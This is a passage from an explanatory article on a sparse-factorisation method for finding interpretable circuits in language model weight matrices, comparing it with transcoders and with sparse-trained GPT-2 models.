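subject to a limit on the total number of nonzero entries, where $h$ is a typical input to the matrix (written here as a row). Column $i$ of $A$ and row $i$ of $B$ form a rank-one part. If the column has five nonzero entries and the row has four, the part reads five numbers, writes to four, and has nine edges. There is no network to predict which parts an input needs. Researchers rank the parts for a task afterwards, with a score like the one in attribution patching.

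As a result, on single matrices from GPT-2 small up to Qwen3.5-27B, the method matched the accuracy of transcoders and a variant of the adversarial method with less than 1% of their training data. Its circuits also needed fewer edges, partly because sparse factors have fewer edges by construction. To check that splitting a matrix into parts was not enough by itself, Yan and colleagues also tried exact factorisations with dense factors, which needed more edges for the same task performance.

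They then replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small at once and compared the result with a model trained, like those of Gao and colleagues, to be sparse from the start. Both models had 26.77 million nonzero weights in these matrices.

| Model | Training text (tokens) | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse factors | 4.2 million | 3.90 |
| Sparse factors, nonzero values trained further | 20.6 million | 3.44 |
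| Sparse from the start | 2,884 million | 3.45 |

Small errors in each matrix had added up, and the further training repaired much of the damage. The trained factors and the sparse model had circuits of similar size for the greater-than task and for choosing a pronoun's gender. On the indirect object and docstring tasks, removing the circuits built from factors hurt performance, while removing the sparse model's circuits did little or no harm.

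About 68% of the weights were zero in this comparison, while up to 99.9% were zero in the models of Gao and colleagues. The comparison therefore doesn't show that factoring a trained model can produce circuits as readable as the one for closing strings. Yan and colleagues examined six top-ranked parts in a greater-than circuit. Four were most active on numbers, quantities or measurements, one seemed to track syntax and one tracked names. The further training also changes the model's weights, so a circuit in the repaired model may differ from the one in the original GPT-2.
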